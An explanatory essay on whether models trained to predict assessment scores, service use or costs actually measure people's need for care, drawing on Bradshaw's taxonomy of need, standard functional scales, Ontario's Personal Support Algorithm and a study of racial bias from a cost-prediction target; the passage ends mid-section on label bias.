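# Construct validity when models are trained to predict human needs

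## How a person's need becomes a number that a model predicts

Construct validity is the degree to which a score or prediction reflects what its users take it to reflect. It matters in practice in care, disability and health services, where agencies use predictions about individual people to help decide who gets support. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) list health care and social services among the fields that already use predictions this way, and point out that a system can be accurate on its training data and still fail to improve outcomes for the people concerned. One possible reason is that the model accurately predicts something other than need.

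In a typical case, an assessor visits an 82-year-old woman at home and rates her on washing, dressing and walking, each from 0 (manages alone) to 4 (depends wholly on someone else). She gets 2 for washing, 1 for dressing and 3 for walking, for a total of 6 out of 12. Her care agency holds several thousand such totals, along with each person's diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays. An analyst trains a model to predict the total from the other records, so that the agency can estimate scores for people nobody has visited yet. The recorded total is the model's target, or label, and training adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to it.

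The agency wanted to know how much help the woman needs. Two steps separate that question from the prediction. The first goes from the construct to a measure of it, and the second goes from the measure to the model's prediction. *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) describes these steps for education research, where analysts train models to copy human ratings of essays or lessons. In the woman's case, the three ratings may summarize her need poorly, since they leave out her memory, her cooking and her nights alone. Or the ratings may be good, but the model may reproduce them badly from hospital records. The usual accuracy figures compare predictions with ratings, so they test only the second step. At best, Anglin notes, such a model learns to replicate the human ratings.

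### What "need" might mean

Need for care is a latent construct, which means that nobody can observe it directly and assessors infer it from indicators, such as whether a person can step into the bath. This is enough to make need hard to measure, and people also disagree about what it is.

*Taxonomy of social need* (Bradshaw, 1972) found administrators and researchers in the British social services using four separate definitions of need. People have normative need if they fall short of a desirable standard set by an expert. Felt need is what people want, and it is measured by asking them. Expressed need is felt need that people act on by demanding a service, for instance by joining a waiting list. People have comparative need if they do not receive a service but resemble those who do.

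The 82-year-old woman could easily meet some of these definitions and not others. She may fall below the agency's standard for washing safely and resemble several neighbours who have a home helper, but tell the assessor that she is fine and never have rung the agency. Bradshaw writes this combination as + − − + and gives health visitors' unwanted postnatal visits as an example of a service that meets it. Each definition can also mismeasure need in its own way. Felt need is underestimated when people do not know that a service exists or are reluctant to admit a loss of independence, and observers suspect that it is overestimated among people who ask for help without "really" needing it. A housing waiting list includes applicants who have since found somewhere to live and omits anyone whom the residence rules exclude.

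Bradshaw also treats "X is in need" as partly a value judgement. Following the social work writer Ronald Walton, he breaks it into three propositions: X is in a state Y; Y is incompatible with the values of the society; therefore Y should change. An assessor with a rating form can establish that X is in state Y, but the other two propositions are judgements about what a society ought to tolerate. Bradshaw therefore leaves policymakers to decide which combinations of the four kinds of need count as "real need", meaning need that it is appropriate to try to meet, and asks researchers only to count the people in each combination.

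Bradshaw calls the area where all four definitions overlap the "g" factor of need, after the general factor in intelligence testing, and considers it the least controversial part. The analogy is loose, because a general factor is one underlying quantity that drives several indicators, whereas his overlap is a set of people who meet four criteria at once. A modeller who treats need as one latent construct assumes that a single quantity lies behind all four. *Social Need Revisited*, an article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009, applies the taxonomy to a district housing authority's assessment of elderly people's need for sheltered housing. It reports fundamental problems both with Bradshaw's approach and with using a word like "need" in making policy. Still, the taxonomy shows that an analyst who labels a column "need" has chosen a definition, whether or not anyone discussed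 it.

### Limitation, need for help, unmet need and service use

Researchers who study care use "need" for at least four different quantities. A functional limitation is difficulty with a task. A need for help exists when the person cannot manage the task alone, even with an aid such as a grab rail or a walking frame. Unmet need is the need for help that remains when nobody helps or the help is not enough. Service use is the help the person receives from an agency.

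People who have difficulty with daily tasks do not always need help with them. Garcia-Davis, Hlaing and colleagues (2025), in *The Epidemiology of the Long-Term Care Needs and Unmet Needs*, analysed a 2021 survey of 7,424 veterans aged 65 or over who lived in the community and received care from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The survey asked about basic tasks, such as bathing and eating, and instrumental tasks, such as shopping and handling money. After weighting, 52.5% of the veterans had a problem with at least one task. Of these, 36.1% managed on their own, 31.6% had all the help they needed and 32.3% needed more. If a model's prediction of "any limitation" were treated as a prediction of need for help, it would therefore be wrong about more than a third of the veterans it identified, by their own account.

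*Unmet need for assistance with activities of daily life among older adults* (Bof de Andrade and Bof de Andrade, 2018) reports a similar split in Brazil's 2013 national health survey. Among people aged 60 or over who had difficulty with basic tasks, 42.6% reported no need for help, 47.0% had help, and 10.3% had no help available for at least one task.

The two surveys found opposite relationships between functional limitations and unmet need. Veterans who managed alone had trouble with an average of 2.71 basic tasks, compared with 4.47 for those who needed more help. In Brazil, among people who needed help, 27.5% of those with one or two limitations lacked it for some task, compared with 8.5% of those with five or six. The wording of the questions may explain part of this difference, because the Brazilian survey counted a need as unmet only when no help was available for a task, while the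 veterans' survey also counted too little help. Unmet need also varied greatly by household. Among unmarried people in Brazil who needed help with basic tasks, 53.2% of those who lived alone had an unmet need, compared with 8.9% of those who lived with others. A functional score cannot stand in for unmet need because it leaves out who else lives in the house.

Some researchers define need for help by limitation alone, which is workable and easy to apply. The Vietnamese study *Unmet needs for care for activities of daily living among older adults* (2023) counts a person as needing care if she finds any of five basic tasks very difficult or impossible. Service use is the weakest of the four guides to need. Garcia-Davis and colleagues observe that it does not show how well a service meets a person's needs, since veterans can use VA services that do not match their needs or that provide too little.

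### What the main instruments record

A functional instrument is a set of items that rates a person's ability to do everyday tasks. Examples are the Katz index, the Barthel index and the Functional Independence Measure (FIM). A needs-assessment instrument is a set of items meant to establish what help a person requires, and agencies often use it to set services or funding. One example is the home-care assessment from interRAI, an international research consortium, which includes several functional scales.

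| Scale | What the assessor rates | Range | Score of a fully independent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz index (modified) | 6 functions, 0 or 1 each | 0–6 | 6 |
| Barthel index | 10 activities, 0 to 15 points each in steps of 5 | 0–100 | 100 |
| FIM | 18 items, 1 to 7 each | 18–126 | 126 |
| interRAI hierarchy scale | 4 items, combined by decision rules | 0–6 | 0 |
| interRAI short form | the same 4 items, recoded 0 to 4 and added | 0–16 | 0 |
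| interRAI long form | 7 items, recoded 0 to 4 and added | 0–28 | 0 |

On the Merck Manuals' *Modified Katz Activities of Daily Living (ADL) Scale*, a person gets one point for each of six functions she manages without help: bathing, dressing, toileting, moving between bed and chair, continence and feeding. *A measure of primary sociobiological functions* (1976) describes the Katz index as hierarchical, with grades that rank people by overall function.

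The Barthel index gives some activities more points than others. According to *Measuring End Results of Rehabilitation of Patients with Stroke* (Wylie, 1967), a physical therapist and a rehabilitation physician set the points after discussing with nurses and doctors how much each activity mattered to the patient and how much it reduced the need for care. The points therefore reflect a professional view of need from the start, which is what Bradshaw calls normative need. Under the guidelines in SCIRE Project's *Barthel Index* (2022), assessors should record what a person does, not what she could do, and treat anyone who requires supervision as not independent.

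According to *Comparing the Functional Independence Measure and the interRAI/MDS* (Glenny and Stolee, 2009), a task force of two American rehabilitation bodies built the Functional Independence Measure (FIM) on the Barthel index in 1983. It has 13 motor items and five cognitive items, each rated by how much help the patient needs, because the designers had the burden of care in mind. Rehabilitation researchers still use the FIM. *Rates and temporal onset of mental health disorders during inpatient rehabilitation* (2025) classes totals of 109 and above as mild dependence and totals below 72 as severe.

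The interRAI scales run in the opposite direction, with higher scores for people who depend more on others. The Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) explains the scoring through vignettes in its *interRAI HC Outcome Scales and Screening Algorithms Reference Guide* (2026). In one, Mr. D uses a wheelchair and needs prompting to move from room to room. He needs help with his hair and teeth, eats without help once someone has cut his meat, and has spent three nights unable to get out of bed to the toilet because of hip pain. He scores 3 out of 6 on the hierarchy scale (50%), 11 out of 28 on the long form (39%), and 6 out of 16 on the short form (38%). His hierarchy score comes from the toilet item alone, while the other two scales add up his scores across tasks, including those he manages better. Glenny and Stolee found no consensus on a single standard scale of daily activities for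 the interRAI instruments, so an analyst who wants one target from this assessment has to choose among them.

Small coding rules also matter. Assessors rate Mr. D's basic tasks on what he did in the last three days, and if an activity did not occur in that time, the summed scales give it the same points as total dependence. For instrumental tasks, CIHI also has a capacity scale. Mr. U's son manages all his father's finances, but Mr. U says he could do it himself if he had to, so the guide's code for him is 0 (independent). Mrs. T's niece manages Mrs. T's finances in the same way, but Mrs. T feels she would be unable to, so her code is 6 (total dependence). A scale based on what actually happened would give them the same code.

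Agencies may hold several such measures at once. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Aged care functional assessment and care needs* (August 2026) is a guide to how four national aged care programmes record function and care needs, from first screening to quality indicators.

### Three kinds of target

With records like these, an analyst can train a model to predict the assessment score, the services or cost that followed, or the assessor's decision. This choice determines which of Bradshaw's types of need the model approximates.

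A score is closest to normative need, because experts chose the items and their points. It relates to help indirectly. A total of 6 out of 12 describes the 82-year-old woman on the day of the visit but doesn't show how many hours of help would suit her.

Services and costs are closer to expressed need, but limited to what the agency could supply. Hours of home care, admission to a care home, or spending over the following year can each serve as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct of interest. The VA's analysts, for example, use the department's own data and Medicare and Medicaid records to predict the probability that a veteran will enter long-term institutional care within two years. Garcia-Davis and colleagues used this probability to choose whom to survey. Staff can reliably record that someone has entered an institution, but entry also depends on whether a daughter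 lives nearby and whether a bed is free.

Several of the interRAI tools, which apply fixed decision rules to the assessment, concern outcomes of the same sort. One sorts people by their likelihood of placement in a care facility within 90 days, another by their likelihood of an unplanned emergency visit. The Personal Support Algorithm sorts them into six groups, which CIHI labels from "very low need" to "very high need". Yet one of the benefits CIHI lists is that the tool can identify attributes that contribute to the personal support people *received*, which matches the support they needed only where the agency has allocated its hours well.

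The remaining option is to predict a decision, for instance that a panel granted 14 hours a week. Training a model on decisions closely follows the reasoning of comparative need: if one person with characteristics A to N receives the service and another person with the same characteristics does not, the second person is in need. Bradshaw thought the difficulty lay in finding the significant characteristics. Training does find characteristics associated with past decisions, but the model cannot distinguish wise decisions from stingy ones. Bradshaw's housing example shows why this is circular: when the authority both sets the standard and picks the tenants, comparative need comes out very close to the authority's own norms.

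### The terms for measurement error

Wylie's study of 1,223 stroke patients illustrates construct validity. He checked whether gains on the Barthel index matched physicians' judgements that a patient had improved, and they mostly did. Where the two disagreed, the most common reason was that the patient had deteriorated mentally, which the physician thought more important than better movement. The index reflected physical function fairly well but the patient's overall state less well, so its validity depends on which of these a user takes it to measure.

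A person's true score is the average they would get over many independent repetitions of the same assessment. Random error is the part of a score that varies from one assessment to the next and averages to zero. Mr. D's hip pain probably caused some random error in his score. If the assessor had seen him in a better week and rated his toilet use as "limited assistance", his hierarchy score would have been 2 instead of 3.

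Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction for a person, a group or a range of the scale, and it does not average out. If a proud man tells every assessor that he copes, each assessment might record his need as five points too low. Ten more visits would not help, because his true score is itself five points below his need. Systematic error that makes a model's target differ from the construct is called label bias.

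Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores rather than random error. It ranges from 0, where the differences between people's scores are all noise, to 1, where they are all differences in true scores. Inter-rater agreement is a related but simpler measure of how often two assessors who rate the same person independently give the same result. The University of Western Ontario's *Katz Index of Activities of Daily Living (Katz Index of ADL)* reports that observers using the index differed in one evaluation in twenty or fewer. But agreement can be high even when the scores do little to tell people apart, as in a group where nearly everyone is independent in daily activities.

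Item response theory is a family of models that give the probability of each answer to an item from the person's level on the construct and the item's properties. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, the probability that a person needs help with a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's level of need and b is the level at which half of people need help with that task. Glenny and Stolee found eight studies that applied Rasch analysis to the FIM, with mostly consistent results: among the motor items, eating is the easiest and climbing stairs the hardest. Help with stairs therefore has a low b and help with eating a high one. With invented values of −1 for stairs and 2 for eating, a person at θ = 0 has a 73% chance of needing help on the stairs and a 12% chance of needing it at meals.

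An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from different groups have different probabilities of a given answer despite having the same level of the construct. For example, in a generation where few men learned to cook, men will get the rating "needs help with meals" more often than women of equal strength, balance and memory, so the item will overstate the men's need relative to the women's.

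Floor and ceiling effects occur when many people get the lowest (floor) or highest (ceiling) possible score, so the scores don't show differences among them. Wylie describes both on the Barthel index. A patient who comes out of a coma but remains helpless can stay at 0, and patients at 100 range from those who barely manage daily life to those who could hold a skilled job. Which end is the floor depends on the direction of scoring. The University of Western Ontario's page uses the term "floor effect" for the Katz index's failure to separate people with little disability, although those people have the highest scores. They would be at the floor on a scale where higher scores mean more need.

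### A running example

An invented population will keep the arithmetic simple. Higher scores mean more need. True need has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of people lie between 40 and 60. An assessor's score is

observed score = true need + random error,

and the error has a standard deviation of 5. Variances add when the error is unrelated to need, which gives 100 + 25 = 125 for the observed scores, a standard deviation of about 11.2. Reliability is 100/125 = 0.8.

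Reliability depends on the population as well as the instrument. If people were more alike, with a standard deviation of true need of 5, the same assessor making the same errors would have a reliability of 25/50 = 0.5.

A score of 60 or more qualifies a person for high support. Real services use similar thresholds. The VA, for instance, typically requires a veteran to be dependent in two or more basic tasks to qualify for a home health aide. In the example, a person whose true need is 57 should not qualify, but she will if the error in her score is +3 or more. If errors follow the normal curve, that happens in about 27 out of 100 assessments, and a person whose true need is 63 scores below 60 just as often.

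The example at first treats a person's true score as equal to their need. This assumption fails when a man understates his difficulties out of pride, or when an item works differently for men and women. Later sections drop it.

People take four positions on what to do when the target is a number like this one. Defenders of standard assessment scores think a tested instrument with the same rules for everyone is the best available target. Others think choosing the wrong target does the most damage, and would replace costs or past service use with something closer to need. Measurement specialists would return to the individual item responses and model how need produces them, including errors and group differences. Critics of automated allocation argue that a predicted need should not decide what help a person gets, even when the prediction is good.

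## The case for using standard assessment scores as targets

Defenders of standard scores usually begin by arguing that care is allocated inconsistently without them. Ontario caps publicly funded personal support (help with tasks such as dressing and bathing) at 120 hours in a patient's first 30 days of service and 90 hours in each later 30-day period. Below that cap, the province had no common standard, and each of its 14 regional agencies set its own rules for allocating hours. Sinn, Jones and colleagues (2017) note in *Derivation and validation of the Personal Support Algorithm* that patients with the same degree of need could therefore receive different numbers of hours, no hours or a place on a waiting list, depending on where they lived.

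Records of need also vary from place to place. *Variations in social care need reporting amongst GP practices in England* (2025) looked at patients with several long-term conditions. Differences between GP practices accounted for about 14% of the variation in whether a patient had any social care need recorded, 25% for daily living needs and 42% for residential needs. Some of this could reflect real differences between their patients, but a model trained on these records would also learn which practices tend to record needs.

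With a standard instrument, assessors ask everyone the same questions and code the answers the same way. If fixed rules turn those answers into a score or a group, two people with the same answers get the same result, whoever assessed them. A patient who disputes the result can look up which answers led to it, and a manager can check whether people with the same score get similar help in different regions. A score of 6 should also mean the same thing in every row of a model's training data.

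Consistency isn't enough, since assessors can apply a bad set of questions consistently. Defenders therefore also rely on predictive validity, which is how closely scores are related to later outcomes, such as the hours of care people receive.

### The Personal Support Algorithm

Sinn and colleagues built the Personal Support Algorithm, one of the interRAI tools, to make the allocation of personal support more consistent across Ontario. It is a case-mix system, which sorts people into groups with similar expected use of care. They chose its decision rules by how well the rules separated patients who received many hours of personal support from those who received few.

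The data covered 128,169 long-stay home care patients assessed in 2013 and 25,800 clients of community support agencies from 2014 to 2016. For the home care patients, the researchers calculated the average weekly personal support billed in the 12 weeks after the assessment. They had no billing records for the community clients, so they used the hours that clients and families reported. They excluded the 1% of home care patients with the most hours, reasoning that exceptional circumstances probably explained those allocations better than clinical characteristics did.

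This study defines need as the hours that care coordinators allocated in the past. The researchers reasoned that these hours reflect the coordinators' judgement of need, because coordinators are health professionals who weigh each patient's need against other patients' needs and the resources available.

A working group of clinicians, agency staff and researchers then built about 20 decision trees. A decision tree splits patients repeatedly, each time on an answer that separates high users from low users. The working group used 70% of the data to build the trees and the other 30% to check them. The final tree had 25 end points, and the working group merged those with similar average hours to form six groups.

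The rules first place patients in Group 1 if they have no difficulty making safe decisions and need no supervision or help with bathing, hygiene, dressing the lower body or walking. They divide everyone else by score on the interRAI short form, the 0–16 scale of daily activities, and then by other answers, chosen according to how impaired the patient is. For people with moderate to high impairment, for instance, poor cognition, unstable health and bladder incontinence lead to a higher group. At the highest level of impairment, a family caregiver's distress can also affect the group.

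| Group | Share of home care patients | Mean weekly hours | Median | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.0 |
| 2 | 45.5% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 |
| 3 | 28.2% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.9–6.7 |
| 4 | 7.6% | 6.9 | 5.7 | 2.7–10.2 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 8.4 | 7.0 | 3.5–13.1 |
| 6 | 5.7% | 11.2 | 12.0 | 6.3–14.8 |

Average billed hours were 32 times as high in Group 6 as in Group 1 (28 times using the rounded means in the table), but the groups explained only 30.8% of the variance in billed hours. Both figures can be true because Groups 1 and 6 together hold only about 12% of patients. Nearly three quarters are in Groups 2 and 3, whose means are 2.5 hours apart.

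The 30.8% is easier to judge in hours. Across all patients, weekly hours had a standard deviation of 4.85. Within groups, the typical standard deviation is

4.85 × √(1 − 0.308) ≈ 4.0 hours.

Knowing a patient's group therefore reduces the uncertainty about her hours by less than one hour a week.

This is a good result for the field. Sinn and colleagues report that other home care case-mix systems explain between 17% and 33% of the variance in what they predict. The result was also stable over time, at 31.4% for 2011 patients and 32.2% for 2012 patients, though it ranged from 25.7% to 41.8% across Ontario's regions. *Resource Utilization Groups in transitional home care* (2023) found a similar pattern when it tested RUG-III/HC, an older interRAI-based system, on 1,184 clients of hospital-to-home programmes. Paid care mostly fell in the expected order within each of the system's seven categories,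 but the categories overlapped considerably.

In a pilot, 28 care coordinators assessed patients and set their hours as usual before seeing the range that the algorithm suggested. The hours they set fell inside the range in 246 of 276 cases (89%), and they judged the range clinically appropriate in 257 (93%). This is good evidence that the rules match existing practice, but hardly evidence of anything more. The ranges came from earlier allocations, so a need that coordinators habitually overlook would be missing from both the allocations and the ranges.

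### What the unexplained 69% could be

Some of the remaining variance probably reflects needs that the algorithm leaves out. When coordinators in the pilot went above the suggested range, common reasons were functional complexity and reminders about medicines or meals. Preference and other sources of help matter too. Coordinators went below the range for patients who wanted less help, paid a carer privately or had enough support in the community. Home care patients reported an average of 6.1 hours of personal support a week from all sources, compared with 4.1 billed hours.

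Supply is another candidate. The pilot's participants worried that some regions could not afford the same median hours as others. Van Hout, van Lier and colleagues (2019), in *Signs of Inequality?*, found large differences of this kind among 2,718 older people who received care from 33 organisations in six European countries. They calculated each person's expected care by multiplying a case-mix weight, from 0.49 to 5.15, by 4.04 hours a week, the sample's average for a person with a weight of 1. Expected care ranged from about 2 to 21 hours a week. Some organisations provided substantially more than expected and others substantially less, even within one country. Unfairness does not explain all of the differences, because several organisations mainly provided nursing and the weights came from Ontario. But the comparison would have been impossible without a standard assessment, which is one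 of the better arguments for having one.

Finally, assessment scores and billed hours both contain error. An assessor may misjudge a patient's abilities, and a hospital stay reduces billed hours without reducing need. When Sinn and colleagues drew up their guideline ranges, they removed patients in Groups 3 to 6 who had received no personal support, because many had probably declined it and might still have needed it.

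Billed hours can't show which of these explanations is right. Take two women in Group 4, one with 3 hours a week and the other with 10. The first may have a capable husband, live in a region with a tight budget, dislike strangers in her house or have a wrong rating for dressing. The billing record would show 3 hours in every case. The 30.8% of variance that the rules explain has the same problem. If coordinators routinely gave people with dementia too few hours, the rules would reproduce the shortfall and it would count as explained variance. Adding the patient's region to the rules would probably raise the percentage without measuring anyone's need better.

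### The validation of the Indicator of Relative Need

Scotland's Indicator of Relative Need (IoRN) is a simpler tool based on a short standard questionnaire. A social worker or health professional rates a person's daily activities, personal care, mental health and bowel care. Fixed rules combine the ratings into a category from A1 (least dependent) to I (most dependent), which helps staff decide on a care package. Many Scottish teams were already using the IoRN when Canny, Robertson and colleagues (2016) published the first independent test of it, *An evaluation of the psychometric properties of the Indicator of Relative Need*.

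A study in Tayside followed 90 people who were in rehabilitation or had just left hospital with a care package. The items within the daily-activity and personal-care subscales were closely related, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.87 and 0.93 (1 is the maximum). Scores were also stable over eight weeks in people whose function the care teams judged unchanged, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.98, but there were only 13 people in this group.

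Agreement on the final category was weaker. When a research nurse and the clinical team each scored the IoRN, their weighted kappa was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Merging the subcategories of A and B raised it only to 0.53. Both worked from the same written notes, so these figures don't include any disagreement from seeing a person on different days or asking questions differently. A standard tool's fixed rules make results depend less on the assessor because everyone combines ratings the same way, but assessors can still give different ratings.

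The IoRN responded to change at least as well as the older instruments. Among people whom the care team judged to have improved, its daily-activity subscale changed by 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 for the Barthel index. The IoRN categories were less sensitive. Of the 39 people who had improved, 19 moved to a better category, and all three people whom the team rated "worse" moved to a worse one. The samples were small, partly because the clinical teams completed only 24% of their follow-up forms.

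Canny and colleagues then linked the IoRN categories of 1,712 older people in Dundee to later records. After adjustment for age, sex and earlier hospital stays, people in category I died at 5.9 times the rate of people in A1 and entered care homes at 7.2 times the rate. The estimate for deaths is very imprecise (confidence interval 2.0 to 17.0). Hospital admission was unrelated to the category (a ratio of 1.1). Home care averaged 5.6 hours a week in category I and 1.4 in A1, but the categories between them were in no clear order. Category D, for example, averaged 1.35 hours and A2 averaged 2.14. An analyst who used the category as a target could be fairly confident about the two ends of the scale but much less confident about the middle.

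### Recent models that predict scores or care

Other researchers have used the outcome of a standard assessment directly as a target. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Long-term Care Needs*, Anezaki, Hiroe and colleagues (2025) used the insurance claims and health check-ups of 284,660 residents of Kobe aged 65 or over to predict certification at Care Level 2 or higher within two years. At Level 2, the Japanese system considers a person unable to do most daily tasks alone. On people held back for testing, the model had an area under the curve of 0.878, which means that it gave a higher risk score to a random person who later received the certification than to a random person who did not 88% of the time. Of the people it classed as high risk, 20.5% received the certification, compared with 5.6% of everyone in the test group.

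Earlier certification at a lower level was among the strongest predictors, so part of the model's success comes from predicting one official assessment from another. Both assessments likely share any systematic error in how the system assesses people.

Famira-Mühlberger and Nowotny (2026), in *Predicting the uptake of long-term care allowance in Austria*, trained models on the health records of almost 474,000 people aged 60 to 85. Their target was a person's first receipt of a cash allowance for people who need more than 65 hours of care a month, as estimated by doctors or nurses under a fixed scheme. The best model had an AUC of 0.891 for predicting who would start in the following month. But when the researchers set it to catch 80% of new recipients, only 3.6% of the people it flagged started that month. The share would probably be lower in the whole population, because about 0.2% of Austrians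 in this age range start in a given month, compared with 0.74% of the sample. The researchers recommend such models for forecasting demand, not for decisions about individuals.

Neither study reports the reliability of the assessments behind its target, so readers can't tell how much of the prediction error comes from the model and how much from inconsistency between assessors.

Rehabilitation researchers have worked directly on functional scores. In *Machine learning-based prediction of activities of daily living in patients with stroke*, Omi and Wada (2026) trained models on routine assessments of 379 patients to predict who would be independent in daily activities. In *Estimating Functional Independence Measure Scores From Japanese Rehabilitation Notes*, Nishiyama, Mine and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model with the scoring scale but did not train it on any scores. The model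 estimated all 18 FIM items, each from 1 to 7, from therapists' notes on 842 patients in one hospital.

The model gave no estimate for two thirds of the items that staff had scored on the same day, because the note contained too little information. Of the estimates it did give, 77.7% were within a point of the recorded score. Repeating the patient's previous score was more accurate overall, with an average error of 0.65 points compared with 0.83 for the model. But on items where the score had changed, which are the ones where a new estimate is useful, the model's average error was 0.83 points, compared with 1.86 for repeating the previous score.

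Nishiyama and colleagues cite earlier work that put the median reliability of the total FIM score at 0.95, with lower values for some items, especially cognitive ones. They could not measure reliability in their own hospital because they had no independent second ratings, and they warn against treating the recorded scores as error-free. They also suggest that the model overestimated scores for the most dependent patients partly because therapists write about what patients manage in therapy sessions, whereas the FIM score reflects what they do on the ward.

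Some models predict care use from claims, without using an assessment. In *Improving Models to Predict Care Utilization Using Machine Learning*, Kitchen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted the following year's hospital admissions and high costs for 350,463 American patients. Their best machine-learning method reached an AUC of 0.891 for high cost, compared with 0.886 for logistic regression. This small gain suggests that the choice of target deserves at least as much attention as the choice of method.

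### Does predicting later care show that a score measures need?

The main objection to all this evidence is that a score can predict later services very well without measuring need, because the score often helps determine those services. Social workers use the IoRN to plan care packages, so people in category I may receive more hours partly because of their category.

Outcomes that an agency controls less directly, such as death, avoid most of this circularity. The IoRN's link with mortality is good evidence that it measures something real about people's condition. But risk of death also differs from need for help. A 40-year-old with a spinal injury may need several hours of help a day for decades but be unlikely to die this year. A valid score can also fail to predict hospital admission if the people with the greatest needs get enough help to stay out of hospital. Canny and colleagues suggest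 this as one possible reason for their null result.

Defenders of assessment scores argue that no better standard is available at scale. To check scores against need itself, an agency would have to observe each person at home for several days or convene a panel to review every case, and the observers would still have to agree on what counts as need. No agency could do this for 128,169 patients. Famira-Mühlberger and Nowotny accept that receiving the allowance is not the same as needing care, but they consider it a "reasonable proxy for substantial care need" because the assessment is standard and the allowance is not means-tested. On this view, scores should be compared with the unstructured judgements and uneven records that agencies would otherwise use.

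Giving everyone a standard assessment may cost more than a government wants to pay. HealthConsult's *Options for the assessment, classification and funding model* (2020), a report for Australia's health department, compared assessing every home care client with a graduated approach in which low-risk clients could get services after a brief screening. The graduated approach scored 87 on the consultants' criteria, compared with 79 for assessing everyone. An agency that adopts the graduated approach gives up some of the consistency that defenders of standard assessment value, and a model trained on its full assessments will have data on few people with low needs.

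The defenders' reply is a convincing case against unstructured judgement but a less convincing answer to the objection, because the lack of a better measure doesn't make a correlation with billed hours evidence about need. How much this matters depends on how the agency uses the score. To forecast demand across a region, the agency needs only the average to be about right, and random errors in individual scores largely cancel out. But when it sets one patient's hours, it has to allow for a typical spread of four hours a week among people in the same group. Sinn and colleagues therefore advise coordinators to consider each patient's wider circumstances, especially social and economic ones, before deciding on the hours.

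## The case for choosing a better target

Assessment scores exist only for people who have been assessed. For everyone else, agencies and insurers mostly hold records of costs and services, and many train models to predict these. Some researchers think this choice of target does more harm than any other flaw in a model, and that changing the target helps more than changing the method. Gains from better methods can be small, as Kitchen and colleagues found when they predicted high costs. The best-known evidence about targets comes from a study of a commercial algorithm in an American hospital.

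### An algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run care management programmes that offer patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they and other payers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained one widely used algorithm's risk scores for patients at a large academic hospital, the data behind the scores, and the patients' health records. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors,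 who considered whether they would benefit.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from earlier research that the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

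The problem came from the choice of target. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims (diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race) to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and its predictions were about right for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of risk scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Checking the predictions against recorded costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong, and the problem appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

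Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients' care. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other possible explanations, such as transport, jobs and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and lower trust in the health system. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of their care came late. Because less was spent on Black patients with the same number of illnesses, an accurate prediction of cost had to understate how ill they were.

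### What changed with a new target

The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. They used two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing.

| Target | Share of all costs from the highest-risk 3% | Share of the highest-risk 3% who were Black |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
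| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but the group included fewer of the most expensive patients. Whether this is a loss depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable, since saving money is part of the aim. They also note that such programmes mostly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs across the board.

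According to the paper's abstract, removing the disparity would have a more dramatic effect, raising the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

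Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen patients at random within each band of risk scores, keeping each band's actual enrollment rate. They would have made up 29.2% if it had enrolled the same number of patients by predicted number of chronic conditions.

The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicts a combination of future costs and flare-ups of chronic conditions. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that moving away from a single target reduced the bias by 84%. Kusner and Loftus (2020) used the case in *The long road to fairer algorithms* to argue for causal models, in which analysts specify how access to care affects costs even when nobody has recorded access.

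The study covers one algorithm at one hospital, though the researchers consider it typical of the industry. Its better target, the number of chronic conditions, is still a proxy for need. A condition counts only after someone diagnoses it, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (an average of 4.3 versus 4.9) despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, a model trained on this target would still underestimate their needs, though by less than the cost model did.

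### Why extra data can make a biased target worse

An agency stuck with a biased target can't always make up for it with more data. Analysts often give a model every variable they have, on the theory that useful ones will help and useless ones will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can fail when the target has label bias, because extra features also help the model predict the part of the target that is not need.

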